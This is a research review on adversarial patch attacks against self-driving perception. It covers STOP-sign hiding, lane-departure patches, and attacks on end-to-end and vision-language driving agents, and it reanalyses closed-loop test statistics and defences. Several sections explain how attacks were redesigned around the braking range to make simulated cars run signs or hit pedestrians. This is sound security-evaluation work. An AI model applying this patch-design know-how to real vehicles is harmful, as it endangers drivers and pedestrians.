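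Wang and colleagues published the larger test of injected detections in 2023. They used SVL's San Francisco map at noon on a sunny day, with a lane-following planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran each of the five combinations of attack and detector ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, from a different starting position each time, and report no violations at any speed.

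| Attack and detector | Overall attack success rate | Reported violation rate | Speeds with a sound unattacked baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 25 mph |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% | 25, 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 25, 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 25, 30, 35 mph |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 25, 30, 35 mph |

In every run, the tracker was already tracking the STOP sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. The attacks hid the sign well at long range, but in the last stretch before braking, the detector found it often enough for the tracker to register it.

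### The speeds at which a clean sign failed

The last column of the table is not in the published results, and it shows a contradiction in them. The table of original attacks reports a 0% violation rate for clean signs with every detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph. But Wang and colleagues excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph from their later tests because the car ran clean signs in those cases, although both tests used the same method.

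The detection rates suggest that the omissions are right and the row of zeros is misleading. To stop at the line from 30 mph at 6.0 m/s², a car must start braking about 15 metres away. YOLO v2 detected the clean sign in 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres and in none further away, so the car has about seven frames in which it could detect the sign before it must brake. If the tracker needs four detections in a row and the frames are independent, it would register the sign in time on about 3% of approaches.

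The 0% entries probably pool only the speeds at which the car stopped for a clean sign, since the text says that no attack caused violations "when the benign performs well". If so, the headline result is based on 11 combinations of attack, detector and speed (110 attacked runs) instead of 15 (150 runs). RP2, the attack with the highest success rate, is counted at only one speed.

The same calculation does not fit the result for YOLO v2 at 25 mph. It predicts that the car would run a clean sign on nearly 40% of approaches, but the reported rate is zero. If the prediction were right, the car would run no signs in fewer than 1% of ten-run tests. The simulated car must have had more room than the published figures imply, or its tracker must have accepted a sign after fewer detections. A repeat of the study should record the distances at which each track forms and braking starts, to show which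 explanation is right.

### How much ten runs can show

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all without a violation | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
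| 59 | 5% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten runs can therefore rule out an attack that usually works, but not one that works on one in five approaches. Pooling the 110 runs lowers the bound to 2.7%, but that bound applies to the average over all 11 combinations, and a single combination could have a much higher rate.

SIB on YOLO v3 at 30 mph could plausibly cause violations that a ten-run test would miss. With four detections needed in a row, the published rates imply that the tracker would fail to register the patched sign in time on about 10% of approaches. This method seems to overstate failures, as the YOLO v2 case shows, so the real figure is probably lower. But even at 10%, a ten-run test would show no violations about 35% of the time. A violation on one approach in ten would be serious at a junction with cross traffic.

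In these simulations, only the starting position and the random dropping of detections changed between runs. The detection rates came from one set of signs filmed with one phone on sunny days. If those rates are wrong for a cloudy day or another camera, more runs would not correct the error.

### Braking at 3.4 instead of 6.0 m/s²

The zero result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues varied the braking, the tracker's hit count H and its reserved age R for the original FTE patch on YOLO v5 at 35 mph.

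| Tracker settings (H, R) | Violations at 3.4 m/s² | Violations at 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 (Apollo) | 20% | 0% |
| 3, 5 (Autoware.AI) | 50% | 0% |
| 4, 40 (research paper) | 40% | 0% |

With ten runs per cell, the car crossed the line in 11 of 30 runs with gentle braking and in none of 30 with hard braking. If braking made no difference, the chance that all 11 crossings would fall in the gentle-braking group is about 1 in 6,000. Braking therefore clearly had an effect, although the true crossing rate with gentle braking could be anywhere from about 20% to 56%.

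The differences between the tracker settings could easily be due to chance. If both trackers need four detections to start a track, one that keeps the track for 40 frames should do at least as well as one that drops it after 6. Yet there were four violations with the 40-frame setting and two with the 6-frame setting. How long the tracker kept a track probably mattered little here because the patch hid the sign at long range, so there was often no track to keep.

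This result weakens the claim that the original attacks have no effect on the vehicle, since 3.4 m/s² is a realistic setting that the PASS planner also used. A repeat of the study should first add ten clean-sign runs per setting to show how many of the 11 violations the patch caused.

### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

Both studies used detectors that are now old. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, YOLO v2 from 2017, YOLO v3 from 2018 and YOLO v5 from 2020. More recent closed-loop tests exist, but their differences from the two studies prevent a direct comparison.

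*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a successful hiding attack in CARLA. The simulated car drove at 85 km/h (53 mph) until the detector found a STOP sign with enough confidence, then braked at a constant rate. It stopped for the clean sign within 2 metres of where CARLA's autopilot stopped. It drove past the attacked sign, and its final position was about 15 metres further along the road.

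This simple car has no tracker that waits for several detections, so one confident detection in time would have stopped it. The attack must have kept the sign below the threshold throughout the useful approach, a stronger effect than the original attacks achieved in the roadside video. But the speed is far above that of most roads with STOP signs. A car braking from 85 km/h at 6.0 m/s² needs about 46 metres to stop, so the patch only had to work while the sign was still small in the picture. The attacked sign was also a digital image in a simulator, and nobody has shown that a printed copy would work as well.

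*Dynamic Deception* (2026) evaluates an appearing attack in CARLA at both levels. Simulated pedestrians wear shirts meant to make the driving model detect a STOP sign. The paper counts the attack as successful at the model level if the model detects STOP signs more often than pedestrians, and at the system level only if the car behaves incorrectly.

*RACF* tested interrupted braking on a small physical car instead of in a simulator, with a version of YOLO v8 as the detector. The undefended car failed in 50% of trials when the sign was hidden for half a second (7 to 8 frames), in 90% when it was hidden for one second, and in 100% when it was hidden for three seconds. These are the most direct measurements of how long a sign must disappear to disrupt a stop, but the times do not apply to a full-size car, which has a different speed, braking distance and tracker.

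The OpenCDA test by Wu and colleagues is the closest successor to the 2023 study. They put a STOP-sign patch in front of a simulated car with a current defence. They used the redesigned attack that Wang's group developed after the original attacks failed, so their test cannot show whether the original patches would now cause violations.

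## Testing how planners, controllers and maps change the outcome

If a patch removes the STOP sign from the tracker's output before the car reaches the near end of the critical range, the car may still stop, because the planner can have other reasons to brake. In other designs, an error passes almost unchanged to the wheels. Testers therefore need to know how the rest of the software responds to a wrong input, and they can learn much of this without a patch.

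### What can still stop the car

Some planners recalculate the target speed in every cycle and release the brakes as soon as a stop sign leaves the tracker's list. Others continue braking to a stop once they have begun, even if the tracker then loses the sign. Neither kind helps if the car never detects the sign.

A quick first test is to delete the sign from the tracker's output for the whole simulated approach. If the car still stops, no patch can cause a violation in that scenario merely by hiding the sign, and the tester can skip the runs that need more computation. Dreossi and colleagues used a classifier that was always wrong for the same purpose.

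If the car still stops, the most likely reason is that its map already contains the sign, as was probably the case for one version of the PASS software. How much a map helps depends on how the planner combines it with the camera. Suppose a patch hides the sign from the camera on 40% of approaches, and 2% of signs are missing from the map. A planner that stops when either source shows a sign misses 0.8% of signs (0.40 × 0.02). A planner that stops only when both show one misses 41% (1 − 0.60 × 0.98). Requiring both does protect the car from false STOP signs, which the first planner would obey.

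In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) reported that robotaxi developers relied heavily on detailed maps but that driver-assistance systems in consumer cars generally did not, because the maps are expensive to make and keep up to date. They also warned that if a car misjudges its position, its map and camera can disagree and cause false alarms even when both are correct.

Extra sensors help less with signs than with solid obstacles. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect a pedestrian whatever is printed on their T-shirt. It can also detect the plate of a STOP sign, but driving software normally uses only the camera to read signs.

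The controller and the vehicle's firmware limit how strongly any command, right or wrong, affects the car. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes such limits in OpenPilot, whose firmware blocks acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s². The braking limit softens a false emergency stop, but it also prevents the car from braking harder when it detects a STOP sign late.

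Wang and colleagues found no violations when OpenPilot's speed controller could brake at 6.0 m/s², but that result may not apply to a real car whose firmware limits braking to less than that. The limit is easy to overlook because it is checked on a separate hardware interface that the simulation does not include. Chen's team had to rebuild the check in software.

Automatic emergency braking can exceed such limits, but it responds to objects in the car's path, so it will not brake if the car fails to detect a STOP sign at an empty junction.

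### Three complete driving agents in CARLA

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues tested how such safeguards affect attacks on complete driving agents. They attacked three unmodified agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition whose entrants often release their code and trained models.

| Agent | Inputs besides the camera | Model's output |
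|---|---|---|
| Rails (2021) | Route commands such as "turn right" | Steering, throttle and brake |
| NEAT (2021) | GPS target points along the route | Waypoints |
| TCP (2022) | Route commands and GPS target points | Waypoints and control commands |

Waypoints are positions that the car should pass through next. The direction towards them is the aim angle, and a PID controller converts this into a steering command:

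command = P × (current error) + I × (sum of past errors) + D × (change in error).

The error is the difference between the aim angle and the car's current direction, and P, I and D are fixed settings. Because the command depends partly on past errors, a weak or brief change in the aim angle may have little effect on the steering. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, NEAT and TCP ignore them and steer towards the target.

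The team chose a straight road and a right turn in Town 2, one of CARLA's urban maps. With no patch present, all three agents drove through both without an offence. The simulated attacker knew the model's weights but not the location rule or the controller settings. The patches were large, at 4 square metres for stopping the car and 6 for steering it.

| Attack | Effect on the car |
|---|---|
| Stopping patch, all three agents | Stopped and failed to finish the route |
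| Steering patch, TCP | Stayed in its lane |
| Steering patch, TCP with the location rule off | Left its lane |
| Steering patch, NEAT | Made the turn normally |
| Steering patch, NEAT with the location rule off | Still made the turn |
| Constant false aim angle, TCP and NEAT | Stayed in their lanes |
| Constant false aim angle, TCP and NEAT with the rule off | Left their lanes |

The steering patches fooled the models. On the straight road, TCP's aim angle pointed left towards the opposite lane, but the agent sent no left-turn command. At the turn, the patch made NEAT's model predict a weaker right turn, but the steering command stayed close to normal. Both attacks would have counted as successes in a component-level test of the predicted path.

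The location rule clearly protected TCP, since the attack succeeded once the rule was disabled. Wong and colleagues suggest that NEAT's car probably still turned because of its PID controller, though they did not test this separately. When they replaced the model's prediction with a constant false angle and disabled the rule, NEAT also left its lane. Its controller can therefore compensate for a weak error, but not a strong and lasting one.

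The stopping attacks probably worked because the location rule corrects only the car's direction, and a car that has stopped for no reason is still pointing the right way.

The team also checked the routes used in the competition and found that the location rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2. Attacks may also fail in the other locations because of the controller or the road layout. The constant false angle may not be the worst case, however. A large error activates the rule, but an attacker who knew the threshold could aim for an error just below it. Earlier work cited in the paper found that such rules can also cause driving errors when nobody is attacking.

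These results are good evidence that software outside the model can block an attack, but the tests were narrow. The agents date from 2021 and 2022, and none of the three uses lidar. The team tested only two places in one town and turned off CARLA's lighting effects on the patches, which makes the attacks easier than they would be on a real road. It also reports no steering attack on Rails, whose model outputs steering commands directly and receives no GPS targets. Such an attack would have shown what happens without the safeguards that protected the other two agents. The team did not try to make any agent run a STOP sign.

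### Why steering errors build up

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* contrasts Wang and colleagues' STOP-sign results with a lane-centring attack that made cars leave their lanes. The results are compatible because the errors behave differently in a closed loop.

Missing a sign does not change how the car is moving, so the misses have no lasting effect if the detector finds the sign while there is still room to stop. A steering error moves the car off course, so the next camera image shows the road from a different position and angle. Even after the error ends, the car is still pointing the wrong way and drifts further until the controller corrects it.

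A single bad camera frame barely moves the car. Sato and colleagues studied OpenPilot's lane centring, which finds the lane lines in the camera picture and steers towards the middle of the lane. In the cars they considered, the steering wheel can turn by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. Even if one frame makes the software command a 90° turn, the wheel turns by only 1.25° before the next frame. At 45 mph, this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

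A longer run of bad frames is far more dangerous. If the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the car's sideways acceleration grows steadily, and integrating it twice gives

sideways movement = v² × k × t³ ÷ (6 × L),

where v is the speed, k the rate at which the front wheels turn in radians per second, t the time and L the distance between the axles. The table assumes a speed of 45 mph, 2.65 metres between the axles and a steering wheel that turns 16 times as far as the front wheels.

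| Duration of the error | Frames | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 | 0.1 mm |
| 0.25 s | 5 | 1 cm |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 9 cm |
| 0.75 s | 15 | 29 cm |
| 1 s | 20 | 69 cm |

Doubling the duration multiplies the car's sideways movement by eight. Sato and colleagues calculated that a car in the middle of its lane leaves it after moving 28.5 centimetres on a local road or 73.5 centimetres on a highway. By this simple formula, leaving the lane takes between 0.75 seconds and slightly over one second. Their attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, well under the 2.5 seconds they allowed for a driver to react.

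Feedback also makes the attack harder, because lane centring normally steers a drifting car back to the middle of the lane. The pattern must therefore keep working when the car is in positions it would never reach without the attack. Sato and colleagues handled this by calculating where each error would move the car and warping the next camera image to match. They compared their patch with one optimised for a single frame and with white lines painted over the same area.

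| Length of the area | Their patch | Single-frame patch | Painted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The figures give the share of attacks that moved the car out of its lane in time. The single-frame patch was also designed to bend the detected lane, so its poor results suggest that an attack on steering must account for the car's own movement. An evaluator who tested only the single-frame patch would have badly underestimated the risk.

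### How far the lane-centring evidence reaches

The printed pattern resembles a dirty repair patch on the road. Sato and colleagues tested it in four ways, but no single test covered every step from printing the pattern to a collision.

The researchers first added the patch digitally to 40 ten-second clips of real driving, trying to steer the car left and right in each. The attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of these 80 cases, depending on how faint the pattern was. They then printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and placed OpenPilot's own camera in front of them. The software's steering command was 24.5° to the left, close to the intended 23.4°, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions.

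The closed-loop test used a 70-metre patch in the LGSVL simulator. The car started from 18 positions in each of two scenes, with ten runs per position, and hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all 360 runs.

The last test used a real Toyota Camry at 28 mph. Instead of laying a patch on the road, the team fed the false lane positions from the simulation into OpenPilot. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. The lane departure warning never sounded, because it used the same lane detector as the steering. The Camry's collision warning sounded in five runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and its emergency braking never activated.

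This is strong evidence that an error in lane detection can cause a collision, but slightly weaker evidence that a printed patch can cause one on a real road. It also covers only one product, OpenPilot, in versions from around 2019. When the team tried patches on other versions of OpenPilot's lane model, an average of 63% still worked.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tests an attack both in simulation and on a real car. The attacker uses roadside objects rather than a patch, shaping and placing them so that the sunlight between their shadows looks like lane markings. The attack caused violations in up to 100% of simulated runs with CARLA and OpenPilot. In a real-world test, a car with a Comma 3X, a device from the maker of OpenPilot, left its lane, which shows that the whole chain from physical pattern to lane departure can work on a real vehicle.

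Chen's 2025 study tested what might prevent such accidents. The team ran OpenPilot 0.9.7 in the driving simulator MetaDrive and had the car approach slower traffic at 50 mph. They injected errors as large as those earlier patches had caused, then tried emergency braking, limits on commands and a simulated driver with a typical 2.5-second reaction time. Attacks on steering were the hardest to counter, though highly alert drivers prevented notably more accidents. Emergency braking showed some potential to prevent sideways accidents. The team stresses that it needs a sensor independent of the attacked camera.

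The simulated emergency brake may have been more effective than the Camry's. It estimates the time to collision by dividing the gap by the closing speed, and applies full braking when

time to collision < speed ÷ 9.8.

At 28 mph this is about 1.3 seconds before impact, with slightly weaker braking starting earlier. The Camry's system did not brake. The comparison is rough because the cardboard boxes entered the Camry's path late. Even so, testers should not assume that a car's emergency braking will behave like a textbook model.

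### End-to-end agents under attack

Boloor and colleagues used painted lines to attack early end-to-end models, which compute steering, acceleration and braking directly from camera images. The model steered sharply left where it should have turned right. The researchers traced which parts of the image had influenced it most and concluded that it had probably confused the lines with a barrier common in left turns.

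Newer agents have more inputs and more checks. Sahu and colleagues tested Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with lidar, on a 1,130-metre route through dense simulated traffic. They disturbed only the camera images. The table gives the driving scores for simulated blur, their most damaging attack.

| Camera frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
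| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Both agents did badly when the attack blurred every frame, even though their lidar still worked. Transfuser also did badly when the attack blurred fewer than two frames a second. Its score of 36 corresponds to two collisions with vehicles, since each multiplies the score by 0.6. A tracker would normally bridge such short gaps in detecting a STOP sign, so the safety margin calculated for trackers may not apply to a model that learns for itself how to use past frames.

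Interfuser has an additional safety controller that restricts its driving commands. Sahu and colleagues credit the controller for Interfuser's generally smaller score losses. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with the controller disabled. The controller also made the car so cautious that, without any attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route. With every 11th frame blurred, the car finished the route but ran a red light. Its score fell by only four points because the extra distance almost offset the red-light penalty.

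The small differences in these tables therefore mean little, though the largest drops are too big to dismiss. Under simulated electromagnetic interference, Interfuser scored 100 in three of nine settings, better than without an attack. The penalties are also exact products of the fixed factors, which suggests that each score comes from a single run. Several runs per setting would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

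*Off the Rails* (2026) tested something closer to a printed patch by placing simulated patches in the scenes of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives. The GTRS-Dense planner lost at most 3.3% of its score on average across the drives, although digital changes to the whole image harmed it badly. In a separate test on one drive, the most resistant planner lost 10.2%. The patches mostly led to head-on collisions and never sent the car off the road or the wrong way. Because NAVSIM does not run a full closed loop, the test may miss errors that build up as the car moves.

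Tests on a real car can also be open-loop. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran path-predicting models on an Audi Q8 in real time. Their attacks moved the final predicted position by up to about 8 metres, but the predictions never reached the car's controls, so the study did not test the car's response. It did not test a physical patch either, because the attacks changed the numbers describing the scene, such as other vehicles' positions and speeds.

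### Driving models that use language

Some recent driving models combine a camera with a language model, which describes the scene and recommends an action in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. Patches on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing were meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and patches on a billboard beside a highway were meant to make it recommend turning right into a concrete barrier.

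The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the attack and 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, or three to four seconds at half a second per frame. Fernandez and colleagues also report that the patches worked from 10 to 25 metres away. The car was travelling at 30 km/h at the crossing and would need about 10 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and hard braking at 6.0 m/s², so the patches worked while it still had room to stop.

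The paper describes the experiments as closed-loop, but it counts an attack as successful when the model recommends the wrong action in a frame, regardless of what the car does next. Under this report's definitions, that is a component-level result. A system-level test would count how often the car hit the pedestrian or the barrier, with whatever controller and emergency braking the vehicle has.

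Other attacks on language models have been tested in ways less like driving. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores the Dolphins model's answers about perception, prediction and planning. Its training pictures show the target from 5 or 10 metres away with the camera tilted by at least 22.5°, whereas a car's camera looks roughly straight ahead. *PhysPatch* (2025) tests general-purpose models, rather than ones built for driving, on only the first picture from each of 1,000 driving scenes. With one picture per scene, it can show that a patch changes a model's answer, but not whether the error would last as the car approached.

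### Which safeguards end-to-end designs keep

End-to-end designs lose some of the safeguards that protect a modular car against a hidden STOP sign, but they can keep the safeguards that work outside the model.

| Safeguard | In an end-to-end design |
|---|---|
| Tracker that keeps a sign for a set number of missed frames | Usually lost; the model may use past pictures, but with no fixed limit |
| Written rule to stop at a STOP sign | Usually lost; the model learns to stop from examples |
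| Map that contains the sign | Needs a separate rule that can override the model |
| Location rule for steering | Kept in NEAT and TCP |
| Controller between the planned path and the steering | Kept if the model outputs waypoints |
| Limits on steering and braking | Can be kept, as in OpenPilot |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | Can be kept, but does not respond to signs |

Most of the remaining safeguards deal with steering or collisions. A model that fails to brake for a STOP sign produces a smooth, straight path that agrees with the route, so a location rule, a controller and command limits would all accept it. Only a map or another independent record of the sign could reveal the mistake before another road user gets in the way.

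An evaluator should test the complete system as its developers supply it, then repeat the test with each safeguard switched off in turn. In every run, the evaluator should record the model's output, the command sent to the vehicle and the vehicle's actual movement. An attack that works only with a safeguard disabled reveals a weakness in the model, but the complete system's violation rate is measured with all safeguards switched on.

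## Repeating the test with stronger attacks and with defences

If a car stops for every attacked sign, the car may be robust, or the attacks may have had the wrong objective. The original patches were designed to make the detector miss the sign in as many frames as possible, not to make a car cross a stop line. A failed attack is good evidence about the vehicle only if the attack was designed to change what the vehicle does, so testers need to repeat the experiment with such an attack.

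Repeating the test with a stronger attack can reverse the result. When Ma and colleagues simulated drives with false STOP signs, only their newer attack made the car stop. This happened even though the detector was YOLO v3, which should have favoured the older SIB attack because SIB's designers had full knowledge of that model. For hiding attacks, the most complete retest used SysAdv, which Wang and colleagues designed after the original attacks had caused no violations.

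### An attack designed around the vehicle

SysAdv modifies an existing attack method, such as RP2 or FTE, in two ways. Wang and colleagues matched the sign sizes used in making the patch to those a moving car's camera records, which are mostly small. They also designed the patch for the critical range only, leaving out distances where a missed sign cannot affect the stop.

A narrower range helps because a patch that has to work at every distance tends to be weak at many of them. In a purely simulated comparison, an RP2 patch made for a wide range of sizes hid the sign in 98.6% of frames from 4 to 5 metres but in at most 1% from 10 to 20 metres. A patch made only for smaller sizes hid the sign in 6.7% of frames from 4 to 5 metres, 68.3% from 10 to 15 metres and 81.1% from 15 to 20 metres. A car at 25 mph has to start braking at least 10 metres from the line, so the second patch is much more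 dangerous to it.

The team tested printed copies of the new signs with the same roadside filming and simulated car as before. The table gives the violation rates, with ten runs per cell. It includes only the combinations in which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes only | Critical range only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
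| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% (extra adjustment) |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | | 0% | 20% | 28% | 72% |

With both changes, the simulated car crossed the line in 43 of 60 runs, compared with none of 60 for the original attacks. This difference is too large to be due to chance. The car had therefore been stopping because the original patches were weak, not because its tracker and planner could handle any patch.

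The averages for the separate changes are less informative, because they come mostly from RP2 on YOLO v2. Without that row, realistic sizes alone caused violations in 6% of runs, the critical range alone in 14%, and both together in 66%. The two 30% cells could also be due to chance. If a change made no difference, three violations in 20 runs would all fall in the ten runs with the change about one time in ten. The data show that the combination works, but not which change contributes more.

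### Why 25 mph was harder to attack

The combined design at first caused no violations against YOLO v5 at 25 mph. The detector still found the sign in about 96% of frames between 10 and 15 metres away, just before a car at that speed has to brake, so the tracker kept the sign. Wang and colleagues then adjusted the pattern, and one of ten runs ended in a violation. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

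The adjustment also weakened the patch further out:

| Distance | Sign missed, both changes | Sign missed, with the extra adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 4.3% | 42.1% |
| 15–20 m | 47.2% | 26.3% |
| 20–25 m | 93.4% | 23.8% |
| 25–30 m | 99.7% | 66.1% |

At 35 mph the car must start braking about 20 metres away, so the adjusted patch would probably have failed at that speed, where the unadjusted one always succeeded. No single patch in these tests worked well against YOLO v5 at all three speeds, so an attacker would have to guess how fast the car will approach. A slow approach is the hardest to attack because the patch must keep working at closer range.

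### Other braking and tracker settings

The redesigned FTE patch was much less sensitive to the car's settings than the original. Across the same six combinations of braking and tracker settings, with YOLO v5 at 35 mph, it caused violations in about 98% of runs, compared with 18% for the original.

The best evidence comes from the runs with braking at 6.0 m/s², because the gentle-braking runs had no clean-sign baseline. At 6.0 m/s², the redesigned patch caused 29 violations in 30 runs and the original caused none. Violations occurred in all ten runs with the tracker that keeps a sign for 40 missed frames. YOLO v5 missed the redesigned sign in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres, so the tracker almost never received the three or four consecutive detections it needs to start a track.

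### Hiding a pedestrian

In their T-shirt test, Wang and colleagues compared the original pattern with a SysAdv version. The table gives the collision rates.

| Detector | Pattern | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Original | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | Original | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 50% | 100% | 100% |
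| YOLO v5 | Original | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Collisions occurred in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and about 82% of runs with the redesigned one. Wang and colleagues' statement that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore applies to their STOP-sign tests, not to every object a patch can hide.

The 47% may overstate the pattern's effect, because the published results include no runs with a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt. With YOLO v2, the car did not reliably stop for a clean STOP sign at 30 or 35 mph. If YOLO v2 was equally bad at detecting distant pedestrians, some of its collisions would have happened without the pattern. Without YOLO v2's results at those two speeds, the average falls to 31% for the original pattern but is still 77% for the redesigned one.

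When the redesigned shirt replaced the original, the average collision rate for YOLO v5 rose from 23% to 80%, while the average miss rate over the nine distance ranges rose only from 53% to 56%. The redesigned pattern was weaker beyond 35 metres but much stronger between 10 and 20 metres, where the car had to decide whether to brake.

These tests were less physical than those on signs. The team added the patterns digitally to recorded video instead of filming printed shirts, so the miss rates do not account for folds in the cloth or changes in printed colour. The simulated software, as described, used only camera input, so the results may not apply to cars with lidar or separate emergency braking.

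### How far the SysAdv results reach

The attackers had white-box knowledge of the detector, and no real car drove towards the signs. Wang and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the attack would work on a real driving system. The estimates are also imprecise because each cell has ten runs. At 95% confidence, ten violations in ten runs imply a true rate of at least 74%, and four in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

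Wu and colleagues came closest to an independent check. They made their own SysAdv patch, attached it to a stop sign on a private road and approached it from 20 metres with a vehicle-mounted camera. The patch had no effect on their undefended detector, a small version of YOLO, between 20 and 12 metres, but the detector missed the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. By contrast, the redesigned FTE patch in Wang and colleagues' video worked best far away and not at all between 5 and 10 metres.

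Wu and colleagues think their camera could not capture enough of the pattern at longer distances. Their result suggests that the crucial long-range effect is hard to reproduce in print, but it does not refute Wang's result, because their patch and camera were different. A car at 25 mph needs about 16 metres to react and stop, and it would normally have detected Wu's printed sign before getting that close.

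Wu and colleagues did get violations in their OpenCDA simulation, where they varied how closely the brightness of a SysAdv patch matched the surrounding scene. The undefended car stopped safely for clean signs at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, at 40 km/h (25 mph), it missed the stop in over half of runs at one brightness setting, but in somewhat more than 10% when the patch fully matched the scene. A second group has therefore confirmed that such patches can make a simulated car miss a stop, and has shown that the rate depends heavily on how the simulator draws the patch.

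### Defences need the same test

Researchers often judge a defence by how much it lowers the attack success rate, which has the same problem as judging an attack by that rate. For example, the redesigned RP2 patch hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 87.8% of frames on average over the nine distance ranges. If a defence restored every detection within 10 metres and none further out, the average would fall to 76.4%, but a car at 25 mph that had not already begun to brake would still cross the line.

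A small improvement in detection at the right distance can help more than a larger one elsewhere. If a defence restores four consecutive detections at 25 metres, a car approaching at 30 mph can register the sign in time, even though the attack success rate over the last 50 metres falls by only about 5 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, is one of the few tested at both the component and system levels. The first of its two versions, AdROD-I, runs ten randomly varied detectors on every frame, each with its own scrambled version of the image. A patch that fools one detector often fails on the others, and the software also treats strong disagreement between them as a possible sign of an attack. AdROD-II normally runs one detector and a tracker. It runs the varied detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears and stays missing for three frames.

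| | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|
| Printed sign missed, outdoor test | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Missed stops up to 35 km/h, simulated | None | None |
| Missed stops at 40 km/h, simulated | None | Rare |
| Larger average stopping margin, 20–35 km/h | | Slightly larger |
| Larger average stopping margin, 40 km/h | Larger | |

AdROD-I had the better detector score, but at speeds up to 35 km/h the car stopped slightly further from the line with AdROD-II. Wu and colleagues explain that AdROD-I can be slow to recover the sign if its detectors do not disagree much at first, while AdROD-II tracks the sign continuously once it has switched on. At 40 km/h the car stopped further from the line with AdROD-I, because the three frames that AdROD-II waits take up more of the braking distance. The differences are small, and either version is clearly better than no defence. But a tester who chose by detector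 score alone would have picked the version with the smaller stopping margin at most of these speeds.

The simulation ran both versions at 20 frames a second, but AdROD-I reaches only 5.4 on the small vehicle computer the team used, so they repeated the drives with slower detection. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed no stops, even at the lowest rates, while AdROD-II missed more at 5 to 10 frames a second. This is reassuring about AdROD-I's low frame rate, but the test, as described, did not add the delay of processing each frame. At 5.4 frames a second, each result would be nearly 0.2 seconds old, and a car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres in that time.

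Wu and colleagues also tried AdROD on footage from a third-party security challenge, recorded with a different camera from a car travelling at 20 km/h. The share of frames in which the detector missed the sign fell from 72–76% to 22–35%. These percentages are consistent with totals of 29 and 32 frames, or multiples of these, so each test may cover only about three seconds of driving. The software did not control the car, so the footage cannot show whether the improvement would have affected whether the car stopped.

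### Defences outside the detector

A defence can also prevent accidents without improving the detector. In one part of their OpenPilot simulations, Chen and colleagues injected false distances to the car ahead and compared safeguards without correcting those distances.

| Safeguard | Hit the car ahead | Left the lane or hit a car beside it | Runs without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
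| Emergency braking that uses the false distance | 80.8% | 0% | 19.2% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Learned controller | 1.7% | 65.8% | 32.5% |

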